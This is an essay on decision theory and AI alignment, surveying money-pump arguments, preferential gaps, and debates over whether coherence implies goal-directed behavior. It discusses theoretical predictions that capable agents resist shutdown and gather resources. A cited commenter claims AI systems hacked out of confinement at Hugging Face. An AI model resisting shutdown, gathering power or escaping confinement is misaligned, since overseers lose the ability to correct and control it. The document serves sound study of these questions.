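Suppose an agent is indifferent between cups with one and two lumps of sugar, and between cups with two and three, but would pay more than two pence to go from one lump to three. Gustafsson turns these preferences into a cycle by attaching small costs to the cups. The agent prefers one lump to two lumps and a penny less, and prefers that to three lumps and two pence less, but she also prefers three lumps and two pence less to one lump. The argument assumes that her preferences are complete and that a small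 cost always breaks her indifference. If a small cost doesn't break it, her indifference behaves like a preferential gap, and Gustafsson would use his money pump for completeness instead.

### The egg, the album and the missing dollar

An agent with a preferential gap between two options is harder to pump, because it has no preference between them for a seller to exploit. Suppose an agent owns the Fabergé egg (A) and has a preferential gap between it and the wedding album (B). The agent prefers the egg to the egg with a dollar less (A ≻ A−), but has no preference between A and B or between A− and B.

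The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump in 1997 in which the agent can swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. It has no objection to either swap, but if it makes both, it loses a dollar for nothing. Gustafsson calls this the single-souring pump. A souring of an option is a version that is worse in one respect and otherwise the same.

The pump is non-forcing, meaning that the agent's preferences permit each swap without requiring it. The agent may keep the egg, or take the album and stop there. Gustafsson accepts that this is a poor way to make money, since the seller may end up with an egg in place of an album. EJT adds that the agent can rule out the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

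Gustafsson answers in two steps. He first argues that giving up the egg is irrational in itself. An agent that makes both swaps knowingly pays for something it could have kept, so the sequence is irrational. If the agent's beliefs and preferences are not at fault, at least one of the two choices must be irrational. The second choice can't be, because by then the agent can no longer keep the whole egg and has no preference between the remaining options. So the first choice must be irrational. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will actually do later, so giving up the egg is irrational even if the agent goes on to keep the album.

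It follows that a rational agent is cautious. If it can have something for sure, it will not move to a later choice where it might end up with a souring of that thing, unless it prefers the other option there to the souring. Caution protects it from the single-souring pump, but Gustafsson then uses this same caution to build a forcing pump. The agent again starts with the egg, and accepting any offer ends the series:

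1. Pay one dollar and keep the egg.
2. Pay two dollars and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album with a dollar less.

At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse. At the third, it can take the album for sure, while refusing might leave it with the album and a dollar less, so a cautious agent takes the album. The second offer is therefore a choice between the album and the egg with two dollars less. The agent has a gap between these, so it might choose either. At the first offer, refusing could cost it two dollars, while paying costs it one, so it pays. Yet it could have refused all four offers and kept both the egg and its money.

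One easily overlooked premise is that the gap must survive a small loss from either the egg or the album. Gustafsson argues that the difficulty of comparing two things should be symmetrical in this way, but a machine's preferences need not be. If taking a dollar from the album made the agent prefer the egg, but taking a dollar from the egg did not make it prefer the album, the agent would keep the egg at the fourth offer. It would then have no reason to pay at the first offer, because caution would also lead it to refuse the second.

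### What is still within reach

The argument for caution depends on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Under this principle, whether an option is rational at some point in a series of choices depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. An agent holding the album can no longer have the whole egg, so it has no reason to let the egg influence its next choice.

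Gustafsson's argument has a strange result in the case of the egg and the album. Suppose an agent swaps the egg for the album, certain that it will keep the album, and does keep it. The agent ends up with something it likes no less than anything else on offer. By Gustafsson's argument, it still acted irrationally, because the swap exposed it to a later choice at which losing a dollar would not have been irrational. Gustafsson considers the objection that an agent with a reliable rule for breaking ties is in no danger of losing the dollar. He replies that this objection works only if violating the rule would be irrational, which would contradict separability.

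The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* describes separability as an assumption that the agent has no memory. This description is too strong, because an agent could remember the egg, and even use that memory to predict the next offer, without letting the lost opportunity affect its choice. But the post is right that separability excludes a possible kind of agent.

Giving up separability is harder to defend in some cases than in others. Suppose the coffee drinker planned to refuse every offer, and sticks to her plan when the seller finally offers three lumps for one. She acts against her preference at that moment, which is the difficulty with resolute choice. An agent that keeps the album because it once gave up the egg acts against no preference, so Gustafsson can't make the same objection to it. He can say only that taking the egg with a dollar less would not be irrational.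 Even if he is right, that is no reason to think the agent will take it.

### Paying a penny to avoid a tiny risk

For continuity, nobody has found a pump that ends in a sure loss. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the sake of the second bar. Bales works out what someone could charge an agent of this kind. Suppose that A ≻ B ≻ C and that the agent prefers B to every gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Let A− be A with a penny less, and suppose that a penny is too little to make the agent prefer B. Then

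A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ pA + (1−p)C for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

If the agent holds the gamble, it will pay a penny to have A for certain, however small the risk of C. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation because the agent gets rid of the risk in return for its money.

Gustafsson agrees that this is only "almost a money-pump argument". His conclusion also requires the principle that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for a change that is almost certain to make no difference. He finds this principle compelling but perhaps less plausible than the ban on sure losses. He also describes preferences that violate continuity, satisfy the other three axioms and can't lead to a sure loss. An agent with these preferences first minimizes the chance of the worst outcome and considers the chance of the next worst only to break ties. If only sure losses count as waste, this agent is a counterexample to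 the claim that every capable agent must maximize expected utility.

It isn't clear that an adversary would gain much from quasi-exploitation. Suppose someone promises an AI infinite value in return for £100. Bales points out that the AI would have to consider whether the person is lying and whether there is a better way to pursue infinite value with the money. He suggests that people who model AI systems could drop continuity, or keep it as a simplifying assumption without claiming that a money-pump argument supports it.

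Gustafsson's later arguments also depend on his earlier ones. His argument for completeness doesn't use the other axioms, but his argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes both, and his argument for continuity assumes all three. EJT infers that if completeness fails, money pumps have not established any of the other axioms. This is true of the full axioms, but not of some weaker versions. The pump against strict cycles doesn't assume completeness, and neither does the pump for a weak form of independence that forbids only outright reversals of preference. So an agent with preferential gaps would still have a reason to avoid the coffee drinker's cycle.

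### From "irrational" to "will not happen"

Gustafsson concludes that violating the axioms is irrational, whereas people who use coherence arguments in AI safety want to conclude that advanced AI systems won't violate them. EJT drew attention to this difference, which is clear from Gustafsson's account of his method. He says his argument against cyclic preferences does not aim to show that they are likely to have bad effects. One possible money pump is enough for him, because he thinks whether someone is rational should not depend on whether they are lucky enough never to meet an exploiter. But a forecaster has to take that luck into account, because cyclic preferences don't harm an AI in this way if it never receives a ruinous series of offers. Whether real exploiters exist is a separate question from whether a pump is possible.

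The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a rule meant to protect agents with cyclic preferences from exploitation, whether or not those preferences are irrational. Under this rule, which he calls self-regulation, an agent avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to a result it would not have picked from the full menu of plans. A coffee drinker who followed it would refuse to pay the seller to go away. Ahmed answered the objection that backward induction still shows her to be irrational by saying that she avoids exploitation. Gustafsson dismisses this answer as irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are irrational, but it is relevant to predicting whether a machine will lose money. Gustafsson's more elaborate pump, which uses gambles to make self-regulating agents pay too, would count against Ahmed's answer.

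An agent can also avoid a money pump by changing its preferences before it is exploited. Gustafsson counts this as a success for money-pump arguments, since the agent had to give up its original preferences. That is reasonable if the question is whether those preferences were rational. But an AI that revises its preferences only when it foresees a money pump could keep the original ones as long as nobody tries to exploit it.

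Most of the premises need one kind of support as rules of rationality and another as predictions about a particular AI system:

| Premise | As a rule of rationality | As a prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separability | Lost options give no reason to choose differently | The system's choices do not vary with the options it has lost |
| Foresight | An agent that knows the offers should reason backwards from the last one | The system knows the offers and does reason this way |
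| Caution | It is irrational to risk a needless loss, even if the agent controls the later choice | The system turns down such risks, even when it would have avoided the loss |
| Small prices | For any strict preference, there is something the agent should be willing to pay | The system's preferences are fine enough to register a small price |
| Exposure | The series of offers is possible | The system will meet such offers, or something has prepared it for them |

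The case for separability as a rule rests on an argument about sunk costs, but evidence that a system will follow the rule would have to come from the system itself. A tester could let it choose between the album and the egg with a dollar less, sometimes after it has given up the whole egg and sometimes with no such history, while keeping all later offers the same. If the system takes either one when there is no history but always keeps the album after giving up the egg, it doesn't choose separably, whether or not it should ignore the lost egg.

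Bales is more optimistic about the money pump for completeness, and suspects that it succeeds for the purpose of modeling how AI systems behave. But he mentions this view only in passing and does not defend it. A defense would have to explain why a system would behave separably when it would lose nothing by doing otherwise.

### What a pump can show about a design

The coffee drinker has the same preferences in every case below. Only her way of choosing and the seller's offers change.

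| How she chooses | Three offers at a penny each | The same, with refused offers repeated | A penny to go away, then free swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges each offer by itself | Loses 3 pence | Loses 3 pence | Loses nothing |
| Uses backward induction | Buys a cup she prefers for a penny | Loses 3 pence | Loses a penny |
| Plans to refuse everything, and does | Loses nothing | Loses nothing | Loses nothing |

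Foresight does not always help the agent. If she judges each offer by itself, she won't pay a penny for a cup she already has or swap one lump for two, and she then gets three lumps for free. She pays the seller to go away only when she thinks ahead.

A person with ordinary preferences can lose money if the offers are strange enough. Suppose a seller pays someone a little more each time they agree to continue, but takes all the money back, plus a fee, if they never stop. Each step looks like a gain, but a person who takes all of the infinitely many steps ends up paying the fee. Some critics conclude that money-pump arguments prove too much, because they would also make it irrational to prefer more money to less, which nobody believes. Gustafsson replies that backward induction can't require anyone to accept every offer, because a person who expected to do so would refuse the first. If he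 is right, the fault lies in how the person chooses, not in the preference for more money.

A critic who presents a money pump against a proposed AI design therefore has to specify the offers, what the agent knows about them, and the rule by which it chooses. The pump then proves that an agent fitting that description is vulnerable. Gustafsson's forcing pump proves that a cautious agent that has two-sided preferential gaps and disregards what it has given up will pay a dollar to keep its own egg. An agent that takes account of what it has turned down doesn't fit that description, and EJT claims that no pump for completeness works against it.

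## Whether any behavior can be redescribed as utility maximization

The coffee drinker loses three pence for nothing only if the one-lump cup she ends with counts as the same outcome as the one she started with. If she wanted a different cup at each moment, she got what she paid for. Redescription distinguishes outcomes more finely, for example by time or by past choices, so that apparently inconsistent behavior fits a utility function. With fine enough descriptions, some utility function fits any behavior.

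### An apple, a banana and a carrot

Suppose an agent pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana at one o'clock, the banana for a carrot at two, and the carrot for an apple at three. If only food and money matter, its preferences are circular and it has wasted three pence.

If each outcome includes the time, the agent chose a banana at one o'clock over an apple at one o'clock, a carrot at two over a banana at two, and an apple at three over a carrot at three. These are six different outcomes, and the preferences among them contain no cycle. Many people also prefer different foods at different times of day. One utility function that fits the agent's choices gives it 1 point each for holding a banana at one, a carrot at two and an apple at three, and subtracts 0.01 for each penny spent.

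A cruder function gives 1 to the exact history that the agent produced and 0 to every other history.

| What the agent does | Utility by the hour | Utility of the exact history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the apple | 1.00 | 0 |
| Swaps once, then stops | 0.99 | 0 |
| Swaps twice, then stops | 1.98 | 0 |
| Swaps three times | 2.97 | 1 |

Swapping three times maximizes both functions. The first at least describes a recognizable taste, while an observer could write the second for any agent without knowing anything about it.

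The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a general version that covers what an agent would do in every situation. Suppose we know the agent's policy, meaning the action it would take after each possible history of the world. Then let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent gets 1 point at every step, and no other policy gets more. Shah notes that the construction is older than his post. A co-author of an earlier paper that used it pointed out that it needs a repair if the agent's actions can end the process. If the policy is to switch off at the first step, following it earns 1 point, but an agent that stayed on at that step and then followed the policy for ten more steps would earn 10. Giving an agent no points from the moment it first departs from the policy fixes this.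 Shah had assumed a process that never ends, where either version works.

A function that gives every history the same utility also fits any behavior, because every choice is then a tie.

### Which differences count

Philosophers knew this problem from debates about human rationality. In the early 1990s John Broome discussed Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences look circular until we count staying at home after turning down the mountains as a different outcome from just staying at home. Broome allowed such distinctions only where it is rational to prefer one of the two outcomes to the other. Philip Pettit instead based them on the properties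 that make the agent want things.

James Dreier saw that without some limit of this kind, no behavior could reveal intransitive preferences. Someone who chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X has met each option twice, at different times and beside different alternatives, so we can always call the two occurrences different options. Dreier proposed asking people whether they distinguish the options in this way. If they don't, their preferences are inconsistent.

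Broome's rule is about which distinctions a person may reasonably draw. To predict a machine, we need to know which distinctions it does draw, and further trials can provide some evidence. Suppose a tester offers the fruit swaps again the next day, but starts at four o'clock with the carrot. If the agent goes around the same circle, the prediction from the hourly function in the table is wrong. An observer can write a new function that fits both days, but only after seeing both. A utility function fixed in advance can therefore fail, even though some function always fits past behavior.

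### What Shah concluded

Shah gives three examples of agents that the construction makes expected utility maximizers: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. None of them seems to be pursuing a goal, and there is no obvious way to exploit any of them. So we can't infer that an agent is goal-directed just because it has an expected utility representation.

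Shah answers the objection that none of these agents is intelligent by arguing that an intelligent one is possible in principle. It might understand very well how to bring about different outcomes but never act on that knowledge. He fully agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but points out that this is a fact about people, or about the processes that produce agents, and doesn't follow from coherence arguments. If designers gave a system an explicit utility function, Shah would usually expect goal-directed behavior, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

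Shah applies the same reasoning to two standard worries about AI. Omohundro defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals in his paper on AI drives, so his predictions about self-protection assume the goal-directedness that some readers thought he had proved. The other worry is that maximizing a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and by mistake gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. Maximizing this slightly wrong function doesn't lead to disaster. The worry makes sense when a system that pursues goals gets an important concept wrong, so Shah thinks people should state it in terms of goals.

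In the discussion of the post, Shah gave another reason to doubt that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem could establish a danger. Nobody thinks AI would be safe in a world without chance, but in such a world the axioms about lotteries don't apply, and the theorem requires little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes. Shah found it incredible that anyone could derive a catastrophe from transitivity alone. He thinks of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With 100 outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs to choose between. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the 100 outcomes is enough to describe them, and if there are also lotteries, 100 numbers are enough. The danger depends on which outcomes get the high numbers, and the theorem doesn't restrict that.

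He thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, and was objecting only to the inference that a system is goal-directed from its intelligence alone. The post's title originally used "imply" instead of "entail". A commenter suggested the change because people often use "imply" for evidence that only makes something more likely.

### Fixing the outcomes in advance

One way to make the claim testable is to define the outcomes beforehand. In 2019, the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared two ways of doing so. The agent's preferences can be over states, which are snapshots of the world at a moment, or over trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. An agent that pays to travel in a circle has wasted its money if it cares about states, but if it cares about trajectories, it may have wanted the round trip.

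Ngo objected that preferences over trajectories rule out no behavior, while preferences over states exclude ordinary human aims, such as writing a book that someone will read every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not contain enough information to tell whether the author succeeded. Shah gave Ngo a similar example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Even under the stricter definition, which considers only preferences over states, an agent never returns to exactly the same state, because after a round trip it is older and remembers the journey.

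Even if the fruit swapper cares only about food and money, it could still have been maximizing expected utility if it expected a fourth offer, worth far more than three pence, for anyone who accepted the first three. Ngo pointed out that if we may attribute any prior beliefs we like to an agent, some strange set of beliefs will justify whatever it did. Requiring the beliefs to be "reasonable" would exclude these cases, but nobody agrees on what that means. He proposed that we stop using formal coherence to predict real behavior and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment.

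A commenter tried to repair the formal claim by treating trajectories as the same outcome whenever no optimization process in our world would care about the difference between them. If a robot twitches at random, nobody cares which pattern it produces, so all the patterns count as one outcome, and a utility function over outcomes can't rank the actual pattern above the others. This blocks the all-or-nothing construction, but a utility function that is indifferent between all outcomes still fits the robot. Ngo answered that if the argument relies on facts about what people and other optimizers care about, the coherence theorems add little to those facts.

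John Wentworth, who later proved the toy theorem about final states, was less ready to give up the theorems. He thought it "wildly misleading" to say that all behavior is expected utility maximization. On his account, a coherence theorem derives a notion of maximizing from whatever notion of resources and outcomes we supply. If we supply a trivial one, such as whole histories of the universe, the result is trivial too. But an *E. coli* bacterium searching for food has limited energy, so the theorems should yield predictions about it. If those predictions turned out wrong, we would learn something about the bacterium, the selection pressures on it, or which theorem we need.

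Wentworth also wanted to specify what a system would do in other circumstances. Suppose the outcomes are the food an agent ends up with and the money it has spent, and that it always prefers to have spent less. A tester gives it an apple, a banana or a carrot in separate trials, offers one swap for a penny, and makes clear that no other offer will follow. If the agent accepts all three swaps, its utilities must satisfy

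U(apple, 0) < U(banana, −1) < U(banana, 0) < U(carrot, −1) < U(carrot, 0) < U(apple, −1) < U(apple, 0)

where the numbers are changes in pence. The utility of keeping the apple would have to be less than itself, so no such function exists.

The test needs both of Wentworth's conditions. Without separate trials, strange beliefs about later offers could justify the swaps. More trials don't help unless the outcomes are fixed, because Shah's function already covers everything the policy would do after every possible history. Shah agreed that the theorems have content in cases like these, and that it is often obvious what counts as a resource for a particular system. He objected to arguments that start only from the system's intelligence.

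### The preferences an agent actually has

Grace replies to Shah that an agent's coherence depends on how its behavior fits the preferences and beliefs it really has, not on whether an observer can find a description that makes it look coherent. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought. An observer could explain these choices by saying that the program likes agreeing to things. But if the program really wants the user to have a better membership and more money, and weighed the two differently in each decision, it is failing by its own standards. It or its makers then have a reason to change it, even if the observer's description fits everything it did.

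Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple enjoys sitting there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars are behaving identically now, but we would expect them to do different things later. Likewise, a twitching creature might be doing what it wants, or might be torn between conflicting urges it would resolve if it could.

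Grace also objects that Shah treats the question as one of logical implication, whereas a forecaster cares about probability. Coherence might rule out no behavior and still make some behavior much more likely. She allows that Shah may have meant only that people could build a coherent agent without goals if they tried, and she agrees with that.

In the discussion under Grace's essay, Ngo objected that she hadn't explained what an internal preference is. The closest she came to a definition was something that tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again describes behavior. He compared utility to health points in a video game. Within the game, you can prove theorems about health points, and a character dies when they run out. People also die from too much damage, but we don't know what a real person's health points would be. Daniel Kokotajlo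 replied that if someone proved that the best way to triage patients involves a number like that, it would be a great advance in medicine. Ngo agreed about triage, but thought that a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go badly wrong.

Grace's distinction is easiest to apply when a system's makers can inspect how it decides. If the gym program stores one value for morning classes and another for money, its programmers can look for the inconsistency directly. If we can infer a system's preferences only from its choices, her reply still depends on how finely we describe those choices.

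### Where the goals come from

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, reviewed Shah's post and thought he had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. She read Yudkowsky as saying that if an agent is goal-directed, then it must be an expected utility maximizer, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying such agents. She agreed with Shah that the theorems don't imply goal-directed behavior and that the result is vacuous without further constraints, and she proposed looking for better assumptions. She also thought we would need powerful goal-directed systems to defend against dangerous ones.

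Shah answered reviews of this kind by saying that readers come away from Yudkowsky's essays and talks believing the stronger claim, whether or not it is there. In the comments on Grace's essay, she and Shah narrowed their disagreement by separating two steps. The first is from being intelligent to having goals in a weak sense, such as a few inconsistent urges toward different outcomes. The second is from weak goals to pursuing them consistently and forcefully. Shah had been attacking the first step. Grace's argument concerns the second, and Shah found it reasonable, though he didn't know how strong the effect is.

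The dispute resumed in 2026, when a commenter under Shah's post asked whether the argument was "actually as bad as it looks". The commenter started from the usual money pump argument against circular preferences, and argued that in almost any reinforcement learning environment where reward depends on later outcomes, training would penalize strategies that go in circles. Natural selection does something similar to organisms, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. An AI could conceivably have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but reinforcement learning "would crush out" such a preference. As a real-world example, the commenter cited the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in which AI systems hacked their way out of confinement. The commenter argued that systems with arbitrary preferences about each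 local decision would have been too incoherent to do that.

The reply was that the argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the agent, for some reason the arguer still has to supply. The second is that if outcomes matter to a highly competent agent, it will do frightening things to secure them. Shah's point is only that the argument needs both parts. One can always describe a desire that is harmless even when satisfied as competently as possible, such as a desire to avoid all planning and act at random. Developers do train systems on outcomes, which is a good reason to believe the first part. The respondent expected future powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thought the lack of a proof left an important opening for alignment research.

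Another commenter in the thread accepted the post's narrower point but called its title false and said it had misled many people. The title's defender replied that Yudkowsky had measured waste by the agent's own preferences. An agent whose preferences aren't about outcomes isn't incoherent in that sense if it satisfies them as well as anyone could. If we define coherence as effectively bringing about future outcomes, goal-directedness follows, but mostly because the definition already includes it.

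The reinforcement learning argument gives a better reason to expect goal-directed systems than any representation theorem does. It is also a different kind of reason, because its strength depends on what the training rewards. If circling loses no reward, or an evaluator rewards how a system acts as well as what results, the pressure toward goal-directedness may be weak, or training may favor other behavior. The pressure toward coherence that Grace describes depends on similar facts.

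### Simplicity as a test

The utility function for the twitching robot seems like cheating because it just lists what the robot did. Several researchers have tried to make this complaint precise. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, the LessWrong writer Brangus (2019) proposed that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximizer. "Best" can mean quickest. Most of us would guess a chess program's next move faster by asking how we would try to win than by working through its code by hand. "Best" can also mean shortest. A program that prints "twitch" over and over is much shorter than one that models the world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks the one that a special utility function rewards, and the longer program's predictions are no better.

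Suppose a robot twitches left or right at random a thousand times. Listing the twitches takes about 1,000 bits. Describing them as utility maximization takes more, because a utility function that rewards exactly this pattern has to contain the same 1,000 bits, and the description also needs a planner to maximize it. For a strong chess program, the utility description is shorter than a list of moves. The rules, the aim of winning and a search procedure take up little space, and they help predict moves in an enormous number of positions.

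The choice of programming language affects these lengths, but Brangus notes that it can change the comparison only by an additive constant, which matters less as the record of behavior grows. Shah replied that many people without technical training find it easiest to think of a laptop as pursuing some goal, yet they shouldn't worry that it will take over the world. This objection applies to the version about what is best for a particular observer, and has less force against the version about program length. Another commenter argued that if we want to know whether a proposed AI would deceive us, finding out whether a utility function predicts it well may require working out its behavior first, and by then we could answer the question about deception directly.

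Laurent Orseau, Simon McGill and Shane Legg had already built a formal test of this kind in 2018. They compared two sorts of description of a system. A "device" description is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" description consists of something the system optimizes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) · P(agent) / P(behavior)

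An agent description that could fit any behavior has to spread its probability over all possible behaviors, so the fact that it fits the behavior that occurred is little evidence for it. The three researchers illustrated the method with the paths of an object moving around a small grid.

In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't require a list of device descriptions. They take a candidate utility function, model a decision-maker that tends to choose options the function rates highly, and measure how much better this model predicts the actual decisions than uniform random guessing. A function that rates every option equally gets a score of zero, so a system can't score well by being described as indifferent to everything. But the score depends on which functions an observer is allowed to try. If these include functions that reward the system's own actions, Shah's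 construction perfectly predicts the robot's fixed pattern of twitches, and the robot gets a high score.

Physical limits on memory are another reason to expect fairly simple policies. An agent that sees one of two signals at each step could have any of 2¹⁰⁰ histories after 100 steps, and no real machine could store a separate arbitrary action for each one. A commenter on Shah's post inferred that the policies of real AI systems can't be completely arbitrary. This argument rules out the agent with the huge random policy but not the twitching robot, which needs only a random number generator connected to some motors.

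### Absorbing a counterexample

Defenders of the universal version can also use redescription to accommodate any proposed exception easily. Suppose an agent with a preferential gap always keeps the album if it has given up the whole egg, but otherwise sometimes swaps the album for the egg with a dollar less. If the outcomes are just objects and money, no utility function explains why the agent's choice depends on what it gave up earlier. But a function can rank "the egg with a dollar less, after giving up the whole egg" lowest if that counts as a separate outcome, and the defender can then say that the agent was a maximizer all along.

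Counterexamples can no longer refute the defender's claim, but it also no longer predicts what the agent will do with eggs and albums. Defenders and critics both have to use one description of outcomes throughout, when deciding whether the agent wasted anything and when deciding whether it has a utility function. A critic who defends the fruit swapper by saying that it wanted the round trip has given it a utility function, and so can't also use it as an example of an agent without one. Much of the apparent force of a coherence argument can come from changing the description partway through. For example, someone might count only money and goods to show that an agent is wasteful, allow outcomes of any kind to show that it maximizes utility, and then return to money and goods to predict that it will gather resources.

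### Agents that care about what they do

The clearest test of the informative version is an agent with preferences over its own actions. A trading program, for example, might get a utility of 1 whenever it makes the most profitable legal trade available and 0 whenever it does anything else. It satisfies all four axioms and can be good at trading. It has no reason to lobby for a change in the law or to copy itself onto other computers, because neither is the most profitable legal trade available. The program therefore fits the universal and predictive versions of the claim, but not the prediction that maximizers will resist shutdown and gather resources.

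Small changes to such preferences restore that prediction. If the program wants to make as many profitable legal trades as possible over its lifetime, it has a reason to extend its lifetime. Shah makes the same distinction between a robot that just twitches and one that tries to maximize the amount of twitching, and he agrees that a superintelligent version of the second would be a threat. Preferences over trajectories may or may not support the prediction. The author who wants a reader every year for a thousand years, for example, has reasons to acquire money and influence. Brangus makes a similar point about the twitching robot's utility function. Suppose someone writes it out as an extremely specific description of how the world must be, without mentioning that the robot's own twitching will produce that world. Although the robot satisfies this function without trying to, a capable agent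 that received the description as its goal would want more computing power and would not want anyone to turn it off.

Mathematical results about resource-gathering therefore need an assumption that excludes agents like the trading program. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved that an optimal agent will use extra resources if doing so gets it strictly higher utility. The twitching robot can't get any more utility, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Alex Turner assumed nothing about what resources are. He randomly assigned a reward to each state of the world and showed that for most reward functions, an agent that cares about the distant future tends to steer toward states that leave it more options. The robot's reward function is one of the exceptions. Turner acknowledged that people might not choose reward functions that resemble random ones, though he thought we could still learn a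 lot from the result about the pressures involved.

Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that writers have used "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the prediction, too loosely for it to have made meaningful predictions about the real world. Arepo also argues that on the best available interpretation, it predicts AI behavior poorly. This criticism applies less to the theorems, since each one states which utility functions it covers.

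Restricting what an agent can do differs from restricting what it cares about. One participant in the discussion of Shah's post cited chess engines, which became superhuman without trying to shut down other programs to free up memory. Another replied that an engine could learn to do this without knowing that other programs exist. A search that expands widely early in a game might use up the computer's memory, and the operating system might then shut down other programs to free some. The engine could then search further, win more often, and so learn to expand widely at the start of every game. Its only actions would still be searching and playing legal moves.

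## Constructed agents with incomplete preferences

Agents with preferential gaps are the most developed candidates for a counterexample to the claim that all capable agents must maximize expected utility. No utility function represents their preferences, so the hard part is finding a dynamic choice rule that keeps them from incurring avoidable losses.

### Remembering what it turned down

EJT proposed a policy under which an agent never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the single-souring pump, the agent can swap its Fabergé egg for the wedding album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar.

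| First choice | Second choice | Result | Under the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the egg | None | Egg | Allowed |
| Swap | Keep the album | Album | Allowed |
| Swap | Swap again | Egg with a dollar less | Forbidden, because the agent turned down the whole egg |

The policy removes only the losing path, and at the second choice the agent has no preference that it would have to act against.

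EJT proves that the policy never conflicts with a strict preference, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent has turned down the egg and must now choose between X and Y. The policy conflicts with a strict preference only if it forbids X for being worse than the egg and the agent likes Y less than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than the egg. But an agent that reasons backwards would have seen that everything ahead was worse than the egg and kept it. If an agent loses money because it didn't know about a trade, EJT attributes the loss to its ignorance rather than its preferences.

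He also claims that the policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness. That seems too strong for the policy as worded, which covers only options the agent has already turned down. In Gustafsson's forcing pump, the first offer is to pay a dollar and keep the egg. The agent has turned nothing down yet, and if it expects to take the album later, it has no preference against paying. It could then end up with the egg but without the dollar, even though it would have kept both by refusing every offer. The policy also lets the agent miss gains. If the agent could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, it might keep the egg at the start and miss the extra dollar.

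### Comparing whole plans

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proposes Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), a rule that also takes future choices into account. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit that. DSM is meant to ensure opportunism, the stronger property.

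A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might reach. Under DSM, the agent decides which plans it may follow in three steps:

1. It strikes out every available plan that it likes less than another available plan.
2. It strikes out any plan that it considers exactly as good as one it has struck out, and repeats this until no more plans go.
3. If some of the remaining plans were acceptable at an earlier choice and others were not, it keeps only those that were.

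The agent may then follow any remaining plan. In effect, it never follows a plan that another available plan strictly dominated at the start.

Step 2 matters only if preferences are not transitive. For example, someone might prefer tea to juice, consider juice and milk equally good, and have a preferential gap between tea and milk. Step 1 removes juice, and step 2 removes milk, which is no better than juice. Most of Petersen's results don't need transitivity, only that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference.

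Step 3 handles the single-souring pump. After the agent has swapped the egg for the album, it can either keep the album or end with the egg and a dollar less, and it has no preference between the two. Ending with the album was acceptable at the start, and ending with the egg and a dollar less was not, so the agent keeps the album. In Gustafsson's forcing pump, only the plans that end with the whole egg or the whole album remain, so the agent never pays. If it can trade the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, it always gives up the egg.

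Petersen proves different results depending on what the agent knows about its future choices.

| Situation | Main assumptions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes are certain, but the agent ignores the future | No cycle contains a strict preference | No forcing pump works |
| The agent knows every choice and outcome | The same | The agent can reach every undominated outcome and no others |
| The agent knows the probabilities of chance events and reconsiders its plan at each step | Stable preferences; the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards | Plans acceptable at the start stay acceptable, and no others become so |
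| The chance of an event may depend on later plans | Stable preferences; backward induction with DSM | The same |
| The agent is unaware of some future choices | Transitive preferences; no chance events | The agent remains free to choose between some options it cannot compare |

The fourth case can arise when someone predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction, so the agent's later plans affect what it is likely to encounter. Backward induction without the third step of DSM can fail even when everything is certain, because it compares only the options available at each choice.

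The results under uncertainty also assume that the agent has precise probabilities and a set of utility functions, and that it prefers one plan to another when the functions agree. The number of plans must be finite, but the series of choices can be of any size or complexity. Given these assumptions, the universal version of the claim is false, because the agent avoids dominated strategies but has preferential gaps, and so has no expected utility representation.

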